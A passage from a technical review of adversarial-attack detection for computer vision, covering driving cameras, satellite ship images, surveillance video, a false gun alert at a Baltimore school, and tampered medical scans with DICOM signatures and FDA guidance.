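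NutNet, which uses a model of normal images to locate patches, was both fast and effective. It took 71 milliseconds and restored the average precision for detecting people from 31% to 77%, the best result. SAC reached 61% and Jedi 59%. NutNet was only average at marking a patch's exact position, so a high score for finding patches doesn't guarantee that the car will detect the person behind them. Zheng and colleagues also found that informed attackers can bypass many existing defences.

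Small patches in large images are also hard to detect. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that PAD often missed patches in high-resolution street scenes and painted over buildings behind pedestrians instead. On one dataset, the attack success rate rose from 38% to 51% after PAD processed the images.

### Checking the cameras of end-to-end driving models

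AdROD and the patch removers protect an object detector, but some newer driving models don't have a separate one. They turn camera images and other sensor data directly into steering, acceleration and braking, so an attack detector can't look for vanished objects or changed labels. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small network that examines only the camera images.

AD² takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views. It reduces each image to 64 numbers, then compares the cameras with each other and the current frame with the previous one. It uses these comparisons to decide whether the images are normal or affected by one of three attacks. In the first, sound waves disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. In the second, electromagnetic interference adds coloured stripes. In the third, small digital changes make the recognition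 system detect objects that aren't there.

Sahu and colleagues first measured the effect of these attacks on two driving models in a simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A car that finishes the route but runs a red light (×0.7) and hits another vehicle (×0.6) scores 42. Continuous blur reduced one model's score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring about two frames a second still reduced it to 36. The other model, which has a separate safety controller, scored 74 without an attack but 100 in three runs with electromagnetic interference. All runs used the same route, so small differences mean little.

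AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. But a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,780 genuine samples could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that rate would cause about 120 false alarms an hour, too many for a car that responds by stopping.

The test also favoured AD² because it used the same three attacks as the training data, in the same simulator, though on a different route. A perfect score under these conditions doesn't show whether AD² checks the consistency of the cameras or only recognises the marks that each attack leaves. When Sahu and colleagues tried to detect the attacks as general anomalies, only the blur was easy to tell from normal images. They did not test AD² against informed attackers, and they left switching to a backup controller for future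 work.

### Ship images on a Jetson

For aircraft, Bouhlal and Brust tested whether measurements from the computer itself could help reveal an attack in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, a 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center. Their recognition model marks ship pixels in satellite images, a task that also arises in coastal surveillance by drone. The model ran on a Jetson on the ground, with stored images.

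Bouhlal and Brust collected three groups of features for every image:

- Image features: brightness, contrast, edges, fine detail, local texture, file size and the error after JPEG compression.
- Model features: the average, maximum and spread of the model's ship probabilities, and the time that its operations took.
- Hardware features: memory use, processor load, temperatures and power consumption, which a standard Nvidia tool recorded every 10 milliseconds.

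Bouhlal and Brust trained a separate classifier for each group and each type of manipulation, with 10,000 genuine and 10,000 manipulated images, and held back 30% for testing. Hardware readings drift as the board warms up and its memory fills. If the board had processed all genuine images first, a classifier could have learned to recognise a warm board. To prevent this, they alternated between genuine and manipulated versions. The table gives the AUC for five of the ten manipulations, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

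| Manipulation | Image features | Model features | Hardware features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one-step attack) | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.493 |
| PGD (repeated small steps) | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.489 |
| Strong black and white speckles | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.501 |
| Mild black and white speckles | 1.000 | 0.587 | 0.490 |
| Mild blur | 1.000 | 0.530 | 0.500 |

The hardware features performed about as well as chance, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.51 for all ten manipulations. The model features helped with some attacks, mainly because of the ship probabilities, while the timings contributed very little. Bouhlal and Brust planned to combine the feature groups but report no figures for a combination, which could hardly have improved on the image features alone.

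The near-perfect image results should be read with some caution. Only FGSM and PGD compute their changes from the recognition model. The other eight manipulations are ordinary noise, blur and inverted colours, and a classifier that flags blur would also flag images from a badly focused camera. Each classifier was trained on the manipulation it had to detect, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it. For FGSM, the image classifier flagged 99.8% of manipulated images and 0.47% of genuine ones. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Bouhlal and Brust call the design real-time but don't report how long detection takes.

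Bouhlal and Brust note that earlier studies of hardware signals disagree. Alam and Maniatakos (2024) used cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory, to detect up to 99.25% of attacks. Derasari and colleagues (2020) found no reliable pattern in processor counters. Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021) monitored graphics processors and reached 80 to 90% accuracy for some attacks on one dataset, but only 65 to 70% on two others.

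### Detecting attacks from power consumption

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) obtained the strongest results from a hardware signal, using much finer measurements on much simpler computers. It monitors a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer, while the chip runs a small recognition model. An adversarial example changes the model's activations, which slightly changes the chip's power draw. AdvScan measures the power draw through a resistor in the supply line, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

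Before deployment, the engineer records power consumption while the model processes about a hundred genuine inputs for each label, and picks one recording per label as a template. The other recordings show how closely genuine inputs normally match it. After deployment, AdvScan records the power during the model's last layer, filters out noise and compares the result with the template for the label the model assigned. It raises an alarm if a genuine input would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching so poorly.

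Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers running models that recognise handwritten digits, small colour pictures and spoken keywords. In 318,400 tests, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms.

The statistical test needs a closer look, however. The paper's formula is

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s/√n),

where x̄ is the average match of the genuine recordings, μ₀ the match of the new one, s the spread and n the number of genuine recordings. With n at 100, this would flag any input more than about half a standard deviation from the average, which is roughly 64% of genuine inputs. The absence of false alarms suggests that the actual calculation compared the new value with the full spread s. The threshold would then be nearly five standard deviations, and about one genuine input in 100,000 would cause an alarm. At that rate, with one attack in 10,000 inputs, 91% of alarms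 would be real, far more than for any of the image-based detectors above.

Two differences in measurement help explain the contrast with the Jetson study. AdvScan's external converter takes about a million samples in the 10 milliseconds between two of the Jetson tool's readings. It also measures a chip running a single task, while the Jetson tool measures an entire Linux computer, including its background processes.

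Speed depends on where the analysis runs. Recognition and checking together take 2.6 milliseconds on the microcontroller, compared with about 1 millisecond for recognition alone. If a second chip does the analysis, the total ranges from 13 to 871 milliseconds depending on the connection. With the slowest connection, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h would travel 12 metres before the alarm. AdvScan can run as a blocking check or in parallel with the model. The on-chip version needs further confirmation, because the microcontrollers take about 5 million samples a second, too few to record the 26 MHz signal that AdvScan uses directly.

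Paul and Zuzak also tested AdvScan against an attacker who knew the detection threshold and weakened each attack until AdvScan no longer flagged it. In all 500 runs per attack method, the input was harmless by then. But this attacker varied only the strength of standard attacks and did not search for inputs with a normal power signature, so the test provides little evidence of how well AdvScan would detect an attacker who did.

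The method would also need regular maintenance in a vehicle. A new chip or a substantial model update requires new reference recordings, and temperature changes or ageing can cause false alarms until someone recalibrates the system. Hardware faults can also change the power signature, so an alarm would be a better reason to switch to a backup computer than to conclude that an attack had occurred.

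## Surveillance and activity-recognition video

A single frame seldom shows whether a person has lain down to rest or has just fallen. Systems that detect falls in care homes, violence in public places or odd behaviour at cash machines therefore use video recognition models, which take a short clip as input and classify the activity in it. Because the result depends on the order and timing of the frames, an attacker can manipulate these as well as the content of each frame, and a defender can check them for signs of manipulation.

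### How a model reads a live stream

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes how these systems usually work. Its example model, C3D, processes 16 consecutive frames at once, or about half a second of video at 30 frames a second. The model's filters cover neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels, so they can respond to movement. For a live camera, the software slides a 16-frame window along the stream and scores every activity at each position. It then smooths the scores over time and uses them to decide what is happening. A single odd window has little effect, so an attacker who wants to hide a fall has to lower the fall score in one window after another, without knowing where each window begins.

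Li and colleagues showed that an attacker could overcome this with a disturbance computed in advance. The model misclassified more than 80% of the targeted activities and still recognised most others, so an operator watching the results would have noticed little. In these tests, the attacker knew the model and its training data and could alter the video on its way from the camera. In many scenarios, adding the same faint pattern to every frame was enough.

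*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes an attack that shifts the colour of each frame uniformly and varies the shift from frame to frame, like a flickering lamp. A 90-frame clip for the main target, the video model I3D, contains about 13.5 million colour values, but the attack sets only three numbers per frame, or 270 in total. A flicker tailored to one video misled the model every time, with an average shift of about 1% of the brightness range. A flicker designed to work on any video, without synchronisation, succeeded in 83% of cases but needed a shift of 18%.

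Those rates come from digitally altered videos. Pony and colleagues also demonstrated the attack in a real scene using a coloured LED bulb, which requires no access to the video stream. A detector that examines one image at a time has little evidence to use, because no single frame contains a suspicious pattern and the flicker can look like a change in the lighting.

Newer models are still vulnerable to manipulated inputs. Many developers now build on video foundation models, which are large networks that others have trained and published. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked systems built this way using only the published network, without knowing the systems' tasks or training data. They report that the attacks worked across 24 video tasks.

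### Comparing neighbouring frames

The most direct defence relies on a scene changing little in the thirtieth of a second between frames. A detector by Jia and colleagues labels every frame separately and flags any whose label differs from its neighbours'. AdvIT, by Xiao and colleagues, predicts a frame from the previous one using optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves. It then tests whether the recognition model gives consistent answers for the predicted and actual frames.

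*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) notes that AdvIT detects an attack but can't correct it. Jia and colleagues' method rebuilds suspicious frames from clean neighbouring ones, but they tested it only against attackers who couldn't see inside the model. Both detectors work best when some frames are clean. If an attacker alters every frame in the same way, neighbouring frames may all produce the same wrong answer.

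Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, replace the optical flow with simple arithmetic. For each frame X at time t, they compute a transition frame,

(Xₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₊₁)/2 − Xₜ,

which is the average of the two neighbours minus the frame itself. Invented brightness values for one pixel show what remains.

| Scene | Previous | Current | Next | Transition value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still wall | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
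| Steadily brightening spot | 100 | 110 | 120 | 0 |
| Still wall, current frame altered | 100 | 104 | 100 | −4 |
| Still wall, all frames altered equally | 104 | 104 | 104 | 0 |

The background disappears, so a faint change to one frame stands out. A small network then classifies each transition frame as clean or manipulated. Thakur and Li train the network without real attacks, using clean transition frames and copies with added random noise. They vary the strength of the noise so that the network learns to recognise disturbances in general.

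PAT flags a video if at least three of its frames look manipulated. It was tested on UCF-101, which has videos of 101 human activities, and on Jester, which has videos of hand gestures.

| Test | Frames detected | Videos detected |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, 9 of 40 frames altered | 83.6% | 92.9% |
| UCF-101, all frames altered | 83.5% | 88.3% |
| Jester, 4 of 16 frames altered | 75.9% | 80.7% |

On a mixture of both UCF-101 attacks, PAT reached an AUC of 94.2% without training on either attack, compared with 77% for the detector by Jia and colleagues. Training on the real attacks raised PAT's AUC to 99.8%. On the sparse attack, PAT scored 97.6% and AdvIT 97%, a difference too small to matter.

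The second row of the table shows that PAT's errors cluster. If the errors were independent, PAT would almost never flag fewer than three of 40 altered frames, yet it missed nearly 12% of the videos. The attack evidently goes undetected in most frames of some videos, as in the tests of voting on road signs.

The three-frame rule also requires a very low error rate on genuine frames. If PAT wrongly flagged 5% of them, with errors independent from frame to frame, it would flag 32% of genuine 40-frame clips. At a 1% error rate it would flag 0.75% of clips, or about 20 false alarms an hour from one camera.

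An attacker who knows how the detector works could evade it more easily with a constant pattern, which cancels out wherever the scene is still, as the last row of the pixel example shows. Li and colleagues had already found that attacks with constant patterns often work. A slow, smooth flicker would also nearly cancel out. The dense attack in PAT's tests varied from frame to frame, so the detection rates don't cover either case.

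### Shuffling and rebuilding the video

A defender can also disturb a video's timing on purpose. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* that activity models rely on movement less than expected. They took 1,900 videos that four models all classified correctly and replaced each with one of its frames repeated throughout. The models still named the right activity in 62 to 69% of cases, because objects and settings, such as a horse and a stable in a riding video, help identify the activity without any movement.

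Shuffling the frames did less harm than freezing the video, but it badly disrupted attacks. A standard attack with changes of up to 4/255 had reduced the four models' accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. After shuffling, three were again right more than half the time, and two came close to their accuracy on shuffled clean videos. The attack's changes form a sequence, each designed for a particular moment.

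Shuffling corrects an attack but does not detect it. An operator could use it for detection by comparing the model's answers before and after shuffling, as feature squeezing does for an image and its coarsened copy. Genuine videos would then cause false alarms whenever their label depends on the order of events. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a person eating crisps in front of a plain wooden wall, where neither the background nor the hand identifies the activity. In surveillance, the order of frames may be the only difference between someone leaving a bag and someone picking it up.

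Constant patterns are a problem here too, because shuffling the frames can't disrupt a pattern that is the same in every frame. When Hwang and colleagues forced the attack to add the same changes to every frame, it became weaker but still misled the four models in 73 to 92% of cases.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, criticise shuffling because it makes attacks harder to compute but does not restore a valid video. Their method replaces a random part of the pixel values with noise to break up the attacker's pattern, then uses a generative network to fill in the gaps. After this treatment, the recognition model correctly classified more than 87% of videos attacked with PGD, which works in repeated small steps, and more than 89% of those attacked with CW, which searches for especially faint changes.

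The same network can also score videos for signs of manipulation. Its AUC was 0.98 for PGD but only 0.79 for CW, so a genuine video would score higher than a CW-attacked one in about a fifth of random pairs. Correction worked better than detection against CW, the fainter attack, so an operator with enough computing power might clean every clip instead of trying to identify the attacked ones. But two of the three versions of FMVP are trained on PGD or CW examples, and an operator who doesn't know the attack should expect those versions to work less well.

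### Testing a batch of frames

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tests whether a batch of recent inputs comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. It makes no decision about any single input, so it can combine many weak signs of manipulation.

USAD computes two measures from the activations just before the recognition model's final layer. The first compares how widely the inputs in each set spread. For a set Z, let

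V(Z) = 1 − average similarity between two different inputs in Z,

where identical inputs have a similarity of 1. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between V for the reference set and V for the new batch. If two clean frames have an average similarity of 0.8 and two new ones 0.5 (the numbers are invented), V rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the discrepancy is 0.09.

For the second measure, USAD adds weak random noise to each input several times and records how the activations respond. The activations usually respond less steadily for adversarial examples than for genuine inputs, as with Falcon's noise. USAD compares the patterns of response in the two sets and combines the result with the first measure, allowing for any overlap between the two.

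A permutation test sets the threshold. USAD pools the reference set and the new batch, then repeatedly divides the pool at random into two groups and recomputes the combined score. It raises an alarm if the score for the real division exceeds 95% of the scores from the random divisions. If the new batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

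Zhou and colleagues tested USAD mostly on images, but also on 65 attacked videos of two UCF101 activities, archery and applying eye make-up. They compared 40-frame clips with clean frames of the same activity. USAD detected 53 of the 65 attacked videos (81.5%) and raised no false alarms on clean clips.

The result is good, but the test was small. If the clean comparisons also numbered 65, an actual false positive rate as high as 4.5% could still have produced no false positives, and at that rate one camera would raise about 120 false alarms an hour. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker for video than for separate images because it assumes independent inputs. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so two clean clips can differ more than randomly splitting the pool would suggest.

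The tests of USAD against informed attackers used only images. One attack tried to mislead the model while keeping the combined score low, but USAD still detected it in 82% of batches of 10 images and in every batch of 30 or more. Another attack made much fainter changes, and USAD detected only 45% of its batches of 50. A recent detector that examines images one at a time detected none of that attack's images.

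### A clean reference set for a live camera

In the video test, the reference frames showed the same activity as the attacked ones. The operator of a live camera can't choose matching frames in advance, because nobody knows what the camera will record. The operator would have to use earlier recordings from the same camera and assume that they resemble the present scene.

Ordinary changes in a scene can also produce a large discrepancy, because USAD tests for a difference, whatever its cause. In a school corridor that is empty during lessons, any two frames might have a similarity of 0.95, which gives a V of 0.05. When pupils fill the corridor during a break, the similarity might fall to 0.6 and V rise to 0.4. The discrepancy is then 0.12, more than in the invented attack above, although nobody has manipulated the video. Nightfall, rain or a new poster could have a similar effect.

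Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the reference set must represent the conditions of use. To measure the effect of a mild, harmless change, they tested a CIFAR-10 model on a newer collection of the same kinds of pictures. The two measures flagged 8% and 10% of the harmless batches, instead of 5%. With thresholds that let only 1% of these batches raise an alarm, both measures still detected more than 99% of attacked batches. An operator could likewise set the threshold using recordings of ordinary changes, but an empty corridor probably differs from a full one much more than the two picture collections differ from each other.

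Separate reference sets for day and night, or for lessons and breaks, would reduce the problem, but someone would have to make sure that every set is clean. If the system updates its references automatically, an attacker could leave a flickering lamp in place until the system treats the flicker as normal.

Brief attacks are also hard to find in a long batch. In image tests with a reference set of 100, USAD detected 65% of batches of 50 in which one image in ten was manipulated, and 96% of batches of 1,000. When only one in twenty was manipulated, the rates were 15% and 40%. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the manipulated share requires about four times as much data. The amount that counts is

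nm/(n + m),

for n reference inputs and m new ones. With n fixed at 100, raising m from 50 to 1,000 increases this only from 33 to 91, and it can never exceed 100. An operator who wants to detect short attacks therefore needs a large reference set as well as a long recording.

### Patterns that hide people

An attacker can also target the object detector that many surveillance systems use to find people before analysing what they do. An adversarial patch on a shirt or a bag can stop the detector from finding the wearer, so the later stages do not analyse that person's actions.

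Recent defences against such patches, including NutNet and AdROD-I, perform fairly well in tests on individual images. But a security guard needs to know whether the system detects a person at any point as they walk past the camera.

A pattern that hides its wearer in 99% of frames has only a 0.2% chance of hiding them for 20 seconds (600 frames) if the frames are independent. The chance rises to 93% if each hidden frame has a 99.99% chance of being followed by another. Real clothing probably falls between these two cases, because it creases and turns as the wearer moves. AdROD's tracking trigger wouldn't help against a pattern that works from the first frame.

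Searching every frame for patches at NutNet's 71 milliseconds per image would take more than two seconds per second of video. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes Themis, which searches only selected key frames and masks any patch it finds. It uses optical flow to estimate where the patch has moved in the frames between. With three key frames a second, a search at NutNet's speed would take about 0.2 seconds per second of video, plus the time for the optical flow. However, an error in the optical flow would put the mask in the wrong place.

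A fixed camera's background stays mostly the same, so simple software can also detect when something large is moving where the object detector reports nobody. This check is hard to do from a moving car. A trolley or a shadow would set off the alert too, so it is better used to ask a guard to look at the picture than to start an automatic lockdown.

### A false gun alert at a school

The response to such a request can matter more than the alert itself. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crumpled snack bag for a gun, and police officers handcuffed him. The footage was genuine, so there was no manipulation for an attack detector to find.

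The system, from the company Omnilert, analysed video from the school's cameras. Omnilert told BBC News that its own reviewers had checked the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's security department reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal still reported the matter to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who asked the local precinct for support. News reports said she hadn't realised the department had cancelled the alert. Armed officers then searched the 16-year-old and found no gun.

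Two groups of people had therefore looked at the image before the police arrived. The first group passed the mistaken alert on, and the second recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert. The police still came because the alert had already reached someone who could call for help independently. Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended", which may be true of its own part but not of the process as a whole.

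A school could send the alert to the principal only after the review, but this would delay the warning if the gun is real. Alternatively, it could keep the early warning and require anyone who calls the police to check the alert's current status first. A cancellation would then have to reach everyone who received the alert, including officers already on their way, and someone would have to confirm that they saw it.

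Alerts about manipulated video would go through the same chain. A warning that a camera's picture "may be manipulated" is harder to judge than a picture of a supposed gun, because a good adversarial example looks normal to the reviewer. If the reviewer cancels the alert because the picture looks normal, the attack succeeds. The reviewer would need other evidence, such as a second camera's view of the same place or a guard's report from the scene.

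## Medical images

Hospitals keep scans for years, whereas surveillance systems analyse video within seconds. Everyone who treats the patient relies on the same file, so someone who alters it can mislead a recognition model, a radiologist or both.

### From the scanner to the radiologist

A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles and computes a stack of cross-sections of the body. Its workstation saves them in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and sends them to the hospital's image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system). A recognition model can then use the archived scan to estimate, for instance, how likely a spot in the lung is to be cancer. The radiologist opens the scan on another workstation, considers the model's result and writes the report.

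The scans an attacker can alter depend on where they enter the network. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) describes this for a typical hospital. An attacker at a scanner's workstation can reach that machine's images, one on the connection to the archive can reach new scans, and one inside the archive can reach every scan in it. In each case the attacker edits the pixels directly, so the change doesn't have to work when photographed, as a sticker on a road sign does.

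Some possible attackers already have legitimate access. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) points out that some healthcare providers and insurers falsify diagnostic codes to influence payments. A manipulated image could support such fraud and make it harder to detect. A company could also manipulate images to make a drug look effective in a trial. Levy and colleagues also consider outsiders, such as criminals who tamper with an unknown number of scans and demand a ransom, and patients who want a fracture to look slightly worse to get treated sooner.

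Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Someone who can read these images can't necessarily replace them. Bortsova and colleagues describe fraud with adversarial examples as a future possibility. Levy and colleagues cite many data breaches but no case in which someone altered a patient's scan to mislead a model or a doctor, so the frequency of such attacks is unknown.

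An attacker who wants to mislead a model also needs to know something about it. Levy and colleagues note that anyone can buy a commercial product and study it. Bortsova and colleagues tested attacks that were developed on the attacker's own model, without access to the target model, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node tissue. The attacks worked much better on the target if both models had been pretrained on the same public set of everyday photographs, and less well if their medical training data differed. Hospitals that buy models built entirely from standard parts and public data are therefore easier targets.

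### Adding or removing a tumour

An adversarial example changes the model's answer but leaves the medical content of the image intact. A radiologist who reads the scan independently can still make the right diagnosis. If an attacker changes the content itself, the radiologist sees false anatomy.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained generative adversarial networks to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it. In these systems, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, which trains the first to make more realistic images. The team hired three radiologists to diagnose 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94% of those with a removed tumour to be healthy. A leading screening model misdiagnosed every altered scan.

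The radiologists had two, five and seven years' experience and did not know about the tampering, according to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021). The test therefore measured how doctors perform when they have no reason to be suspicious, as is normal in a hospital.

In one sense the screening model was correct, because the altered image did contain the tumour it reported. A detector that monitors the model may therefore find nothing wrong, as with a photo held up to a phone.

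Bortsova and colleagues consider adversarial examples the more likely threat. They argue that realistic changes to anatomy are hard to control and may take a lot of training data to produce, while faint noise always looks realistic. The results for lung scans weaken that argument. Noise also achieves little where a radiologist reads every scan without relying on the model.

Removing a tumour from an image is also harder to correct than adding one. A false tumour normally leads to further tests, which may reveal the error before treatment starts, but nobody has a reason to look again when the image no longer shows a tumour.

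### High accuracy on known attacks

Detectors for adversarial examples have done well in some medical tests. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained three recognition models to identify cancer in chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. The models were right in 75%, 76% and 92% of cases, respectively. PGD, the attack that works in repeated small steps, cut their accuracy to 26%, 24% and 8%. It changed no pixel by more than 0.004, which is about 1/255 of the full range if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

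Joel and colleagues then trained five attack detectors on genuine images and on adversarial examples from BIM, a close relative of PGD. Two detectors, ResNet and DenseNet, were complete image networks, and the other three applied simpler classifiers to features from a DenseNet. Half of each test set consisted of genuine images, and the other half consisted of manipulated copies of them. Against PGD at a strength of 0.004, ResNet correctly classified 100% of the CT images and mammograms and 90% of the MRI images as genuine or manipulated.

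Other combinations had lower accuracy at the same strength. On MRI scans, ResNet reached 73% against FGSM, the one-step attack. A random forest, one of the simpler classifiers, reached 59% on mammograms against FGSM, where guessing would give 50%. Stronger changes were easier to detect. When the limit doubled to 0.008, DenseNet's accuracy on MRI scans attacked with BIM rose from 76% to 92%.

The detectors missed more attacks when the changes to the image were smaller than 0.004. Joel and colleagues argue that these misses matter less because such faint changes seldom alter the diagnosis. Training a detector on fainter changes helps until they become too faint for it to learn much from. Their argument applies only to the three attacks they tried, and they note that more sophisticated ones exist.

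A detector that is 90% accurate on a test set in which half the scans are manipulated could have a false positive rate anywhere from 0 to 20%. If that rate is 10% and one scan in 10,000 is manipulated, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

Joel and colleagues also measured how much detection helps diagnosis when half of the scans are manipulated. Discarding the images that ResNet flagged raised the CT model's accuracy from 51% to 76% and the MRI model's from 50% to 74%. Genuine scans that the detector discarded count as errors in these figures, but manipulated scans that it caught are left out, although those patients still need a diagnosis. Training the recognition model itself on adversarial examples gave higher accuracy than detection for MRI (88% against 74%) but lower accuracy for mammograms (67% against 76%).

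### What informed attackers achieved

Levy and colleagues rebuilt five published defences for medical images and tested each one with attacks that took the defence into account. Two of them, MGM and GMM, detect attacks by looking for unusual activations in the model's last hidden layer, and GMM also trains the model on adversarial examples. The other three make the model harder to mislead. Ensemble averages the answers of several models, Denoiser trains the model to resist noise, and RBF adds layers that should make it less sensitive to small changes. The table gives the accuracy of the defended systems.

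| Defence | Images | No attack | Standard attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-rays | 95% | 90% | 4% |
| GMM | Chest X-rays | 80% | 45% | 19% |
| GMM | Retinal scans | 99% | 52% | 14% |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 85% | 80% | 0% |
| Denoiser | Chest X-rays | 86% | 43% | 3% |
| RBF | Chest X-rays | 85% | 50% | 23% |

MGM's AUC fell from 97% against the standard attack to 0% against the informed one. An AUC of 0% means that MGM scored every manipulated image as more normal than every genuine one.

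The attackers usually knew every detail of the defence. Against Denoiser they knew the design but not the trained model, and accuracy still fell to 3%. The results for Ensemble and RBF are less direct evidence about the published designs than the other results are, because Levy and colleagues replaced the underlying networks after those designs performed poorly on the available images.

These results are compatible with those of Joel and colleagues, whose attacks were not designed to evade the detectors. MGM also performed well when Levy and colleagues tested it against attacks of that kind. Joel and colleagues cite MGM as evidence that detection is feasible, although Levy and colleagues had evaded it a year earlier.

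Levy and colleagues did not test the five detectors from the cancer study, so the table does not show how resistant those detectors are. But ResNet and DenseNet, the two most accurate overall, are ordinary networks with no special protection against an informed attacker.

Newer research has not closed this gap. Babuc (2026), in *DAPHne*, describes a detector for microscope images of cells and tissue. It combines two signs of an attack in one score,

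S = αg + (1 − α)(1 − c),

where g measures how strongly the model reacts to small changes in the image, c is the model's top probability and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With a threshold that about 2% of genuine images exceed, DAPHne flagged 85 to 92% of images from FGSM and PGD, and 82% of those from a generative network. Feature squeezing, the method from 2017, flagged 82 to 83% of the FGSM and PGD images, so the gain is modest. Babuc leaves informed attackers to future work.

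The score also tends to be higher for difficult cases, even when the image is genuine. In an invented example with α at 0.5, a typical healthy cell with a g of 0.1 and a c of 0.95 would score 0.075, while a genuine cell on the border between two diagnoses, with a g of 0.6 and a c of 0.5, would score 0.55. If the system withholds the model's result after an alarm, doctors lose it mostly in the cases where they could use a second opinion.

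### Signed images

Levy and colleagues advise hospitals to secure their networks and sign their images instead of relying on attack detectors. A hospital can do this more easily than a carmaker, because it controls the image from the scanner to the diagnosis.

To sign a scan, the scanner computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes unpredictably if even one pixel changes. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds and stores the result in the file as the signature. The radiologist's workstation or the recognition model decrypts the signature with the matching public key and compares it with a new hash of the received image. If the two differ, something has changed since the scanner signed the file. The check detects an added tumour and faint noise equally well because it doesn't depend on what the change looks like. Knowing how the check works doesn't help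 an attacker who lacks the private key.

DICOM has included signatures since 2001. The current edition, DICOM (2026), also lets a technician or physician request a signature when approving an image. Anyone can later verify that the pixels are the ones the approver saw.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the image was right when the scanner signed it, because malware on the scanner could have altered it first. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025), a review of attacks and defences, includes image reconstruction among the tasks at risk. Reconstruction turns the scanner's measurements into a picture, so it happens before that picture can be signed. A signature that covers only the pixels also can't show that the scan belongs to the patient named in the file.

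An invalid signature doesn't prove an attack, because software that recompresses an image also changes its pixels and therefore its hash. If this happens to one file in 10,000 and an attacker alters one in a million, only about 1% of failed checks come from an attack. The other 99% still identify files that have changed, whereas a statistical detector can raise a false alarm on an unchanged file.

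Attackers can also delete the signature. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, warn that an altered file then looks like an ordinary unsigned one in hospitals that use both signed and unsigned images. A workstation would need to know which scanners sign their images and raise an alarm when an image from one of them has no signature. Signatures also expire after a few years. Signing every image again before then is impractical for a large archive, so Eichelberg and colleagues discuss timestamps from a trusted third party as an alternative, although these need renewal too.

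The main obstacle is that most scanners don't support signatures, as Eichelberg and colleagues found in 2020. They describe a workaround in which a small computer beside the scanner signs each image on its way to the archive. An attacker with access to the scanner, or to the cable between it and that computer, can still alter an image unnoticed before it is signed. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* reports that manufacturers have largely failed to build in DICOM's security features. Levy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that some scanners could sign images. None of these sources gives a figure for how many hospitals sign their images.

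Watermarks hidden in the pixels are harder to remove than signatures. But they degrade the image, and a recognition model might learn to respond to the watermark instead of the disease. No standard exists for these watermarks either.

Network security also protects unsigned images, and Levy and colleagues recommend encrypted connections and regular updates. But encrypted connections don't protect a scan once it is in the archive, and neither encryption nor updates stop a clinic from altering its own images to defraud an insurer. A signature could help the insurer in that case, provided the clinic's staff can't use the scanner's key.

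### US guidance on authentic inputs

The EU has separate duties for medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses altered inputs in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance issued on 3 February 2026 that also applies to devices containing AI. The agency recommends that devices verify that incoming data comes from a known source and was not altered in transit, and that they be able to prove the authenticity of the data they produce. A scanner could do this by signing its images.

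The FDA warns manufacturers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks. These simple checksums reveal accidental errors, but an attacker can alter the data and compute a new checksum to match. The agency also advises against outdated cryptography, yet DICOM still accepts signatures based on MD5, a hash function that cryptographers have long discouraged.

The guidance isn't binding, so it doesn't oblige manufacturers to sign scans. But since March 2023, the law behind it, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has required manufacturers to submit cybersecurity information when they seek authorisation for a device that can connect to the internet.

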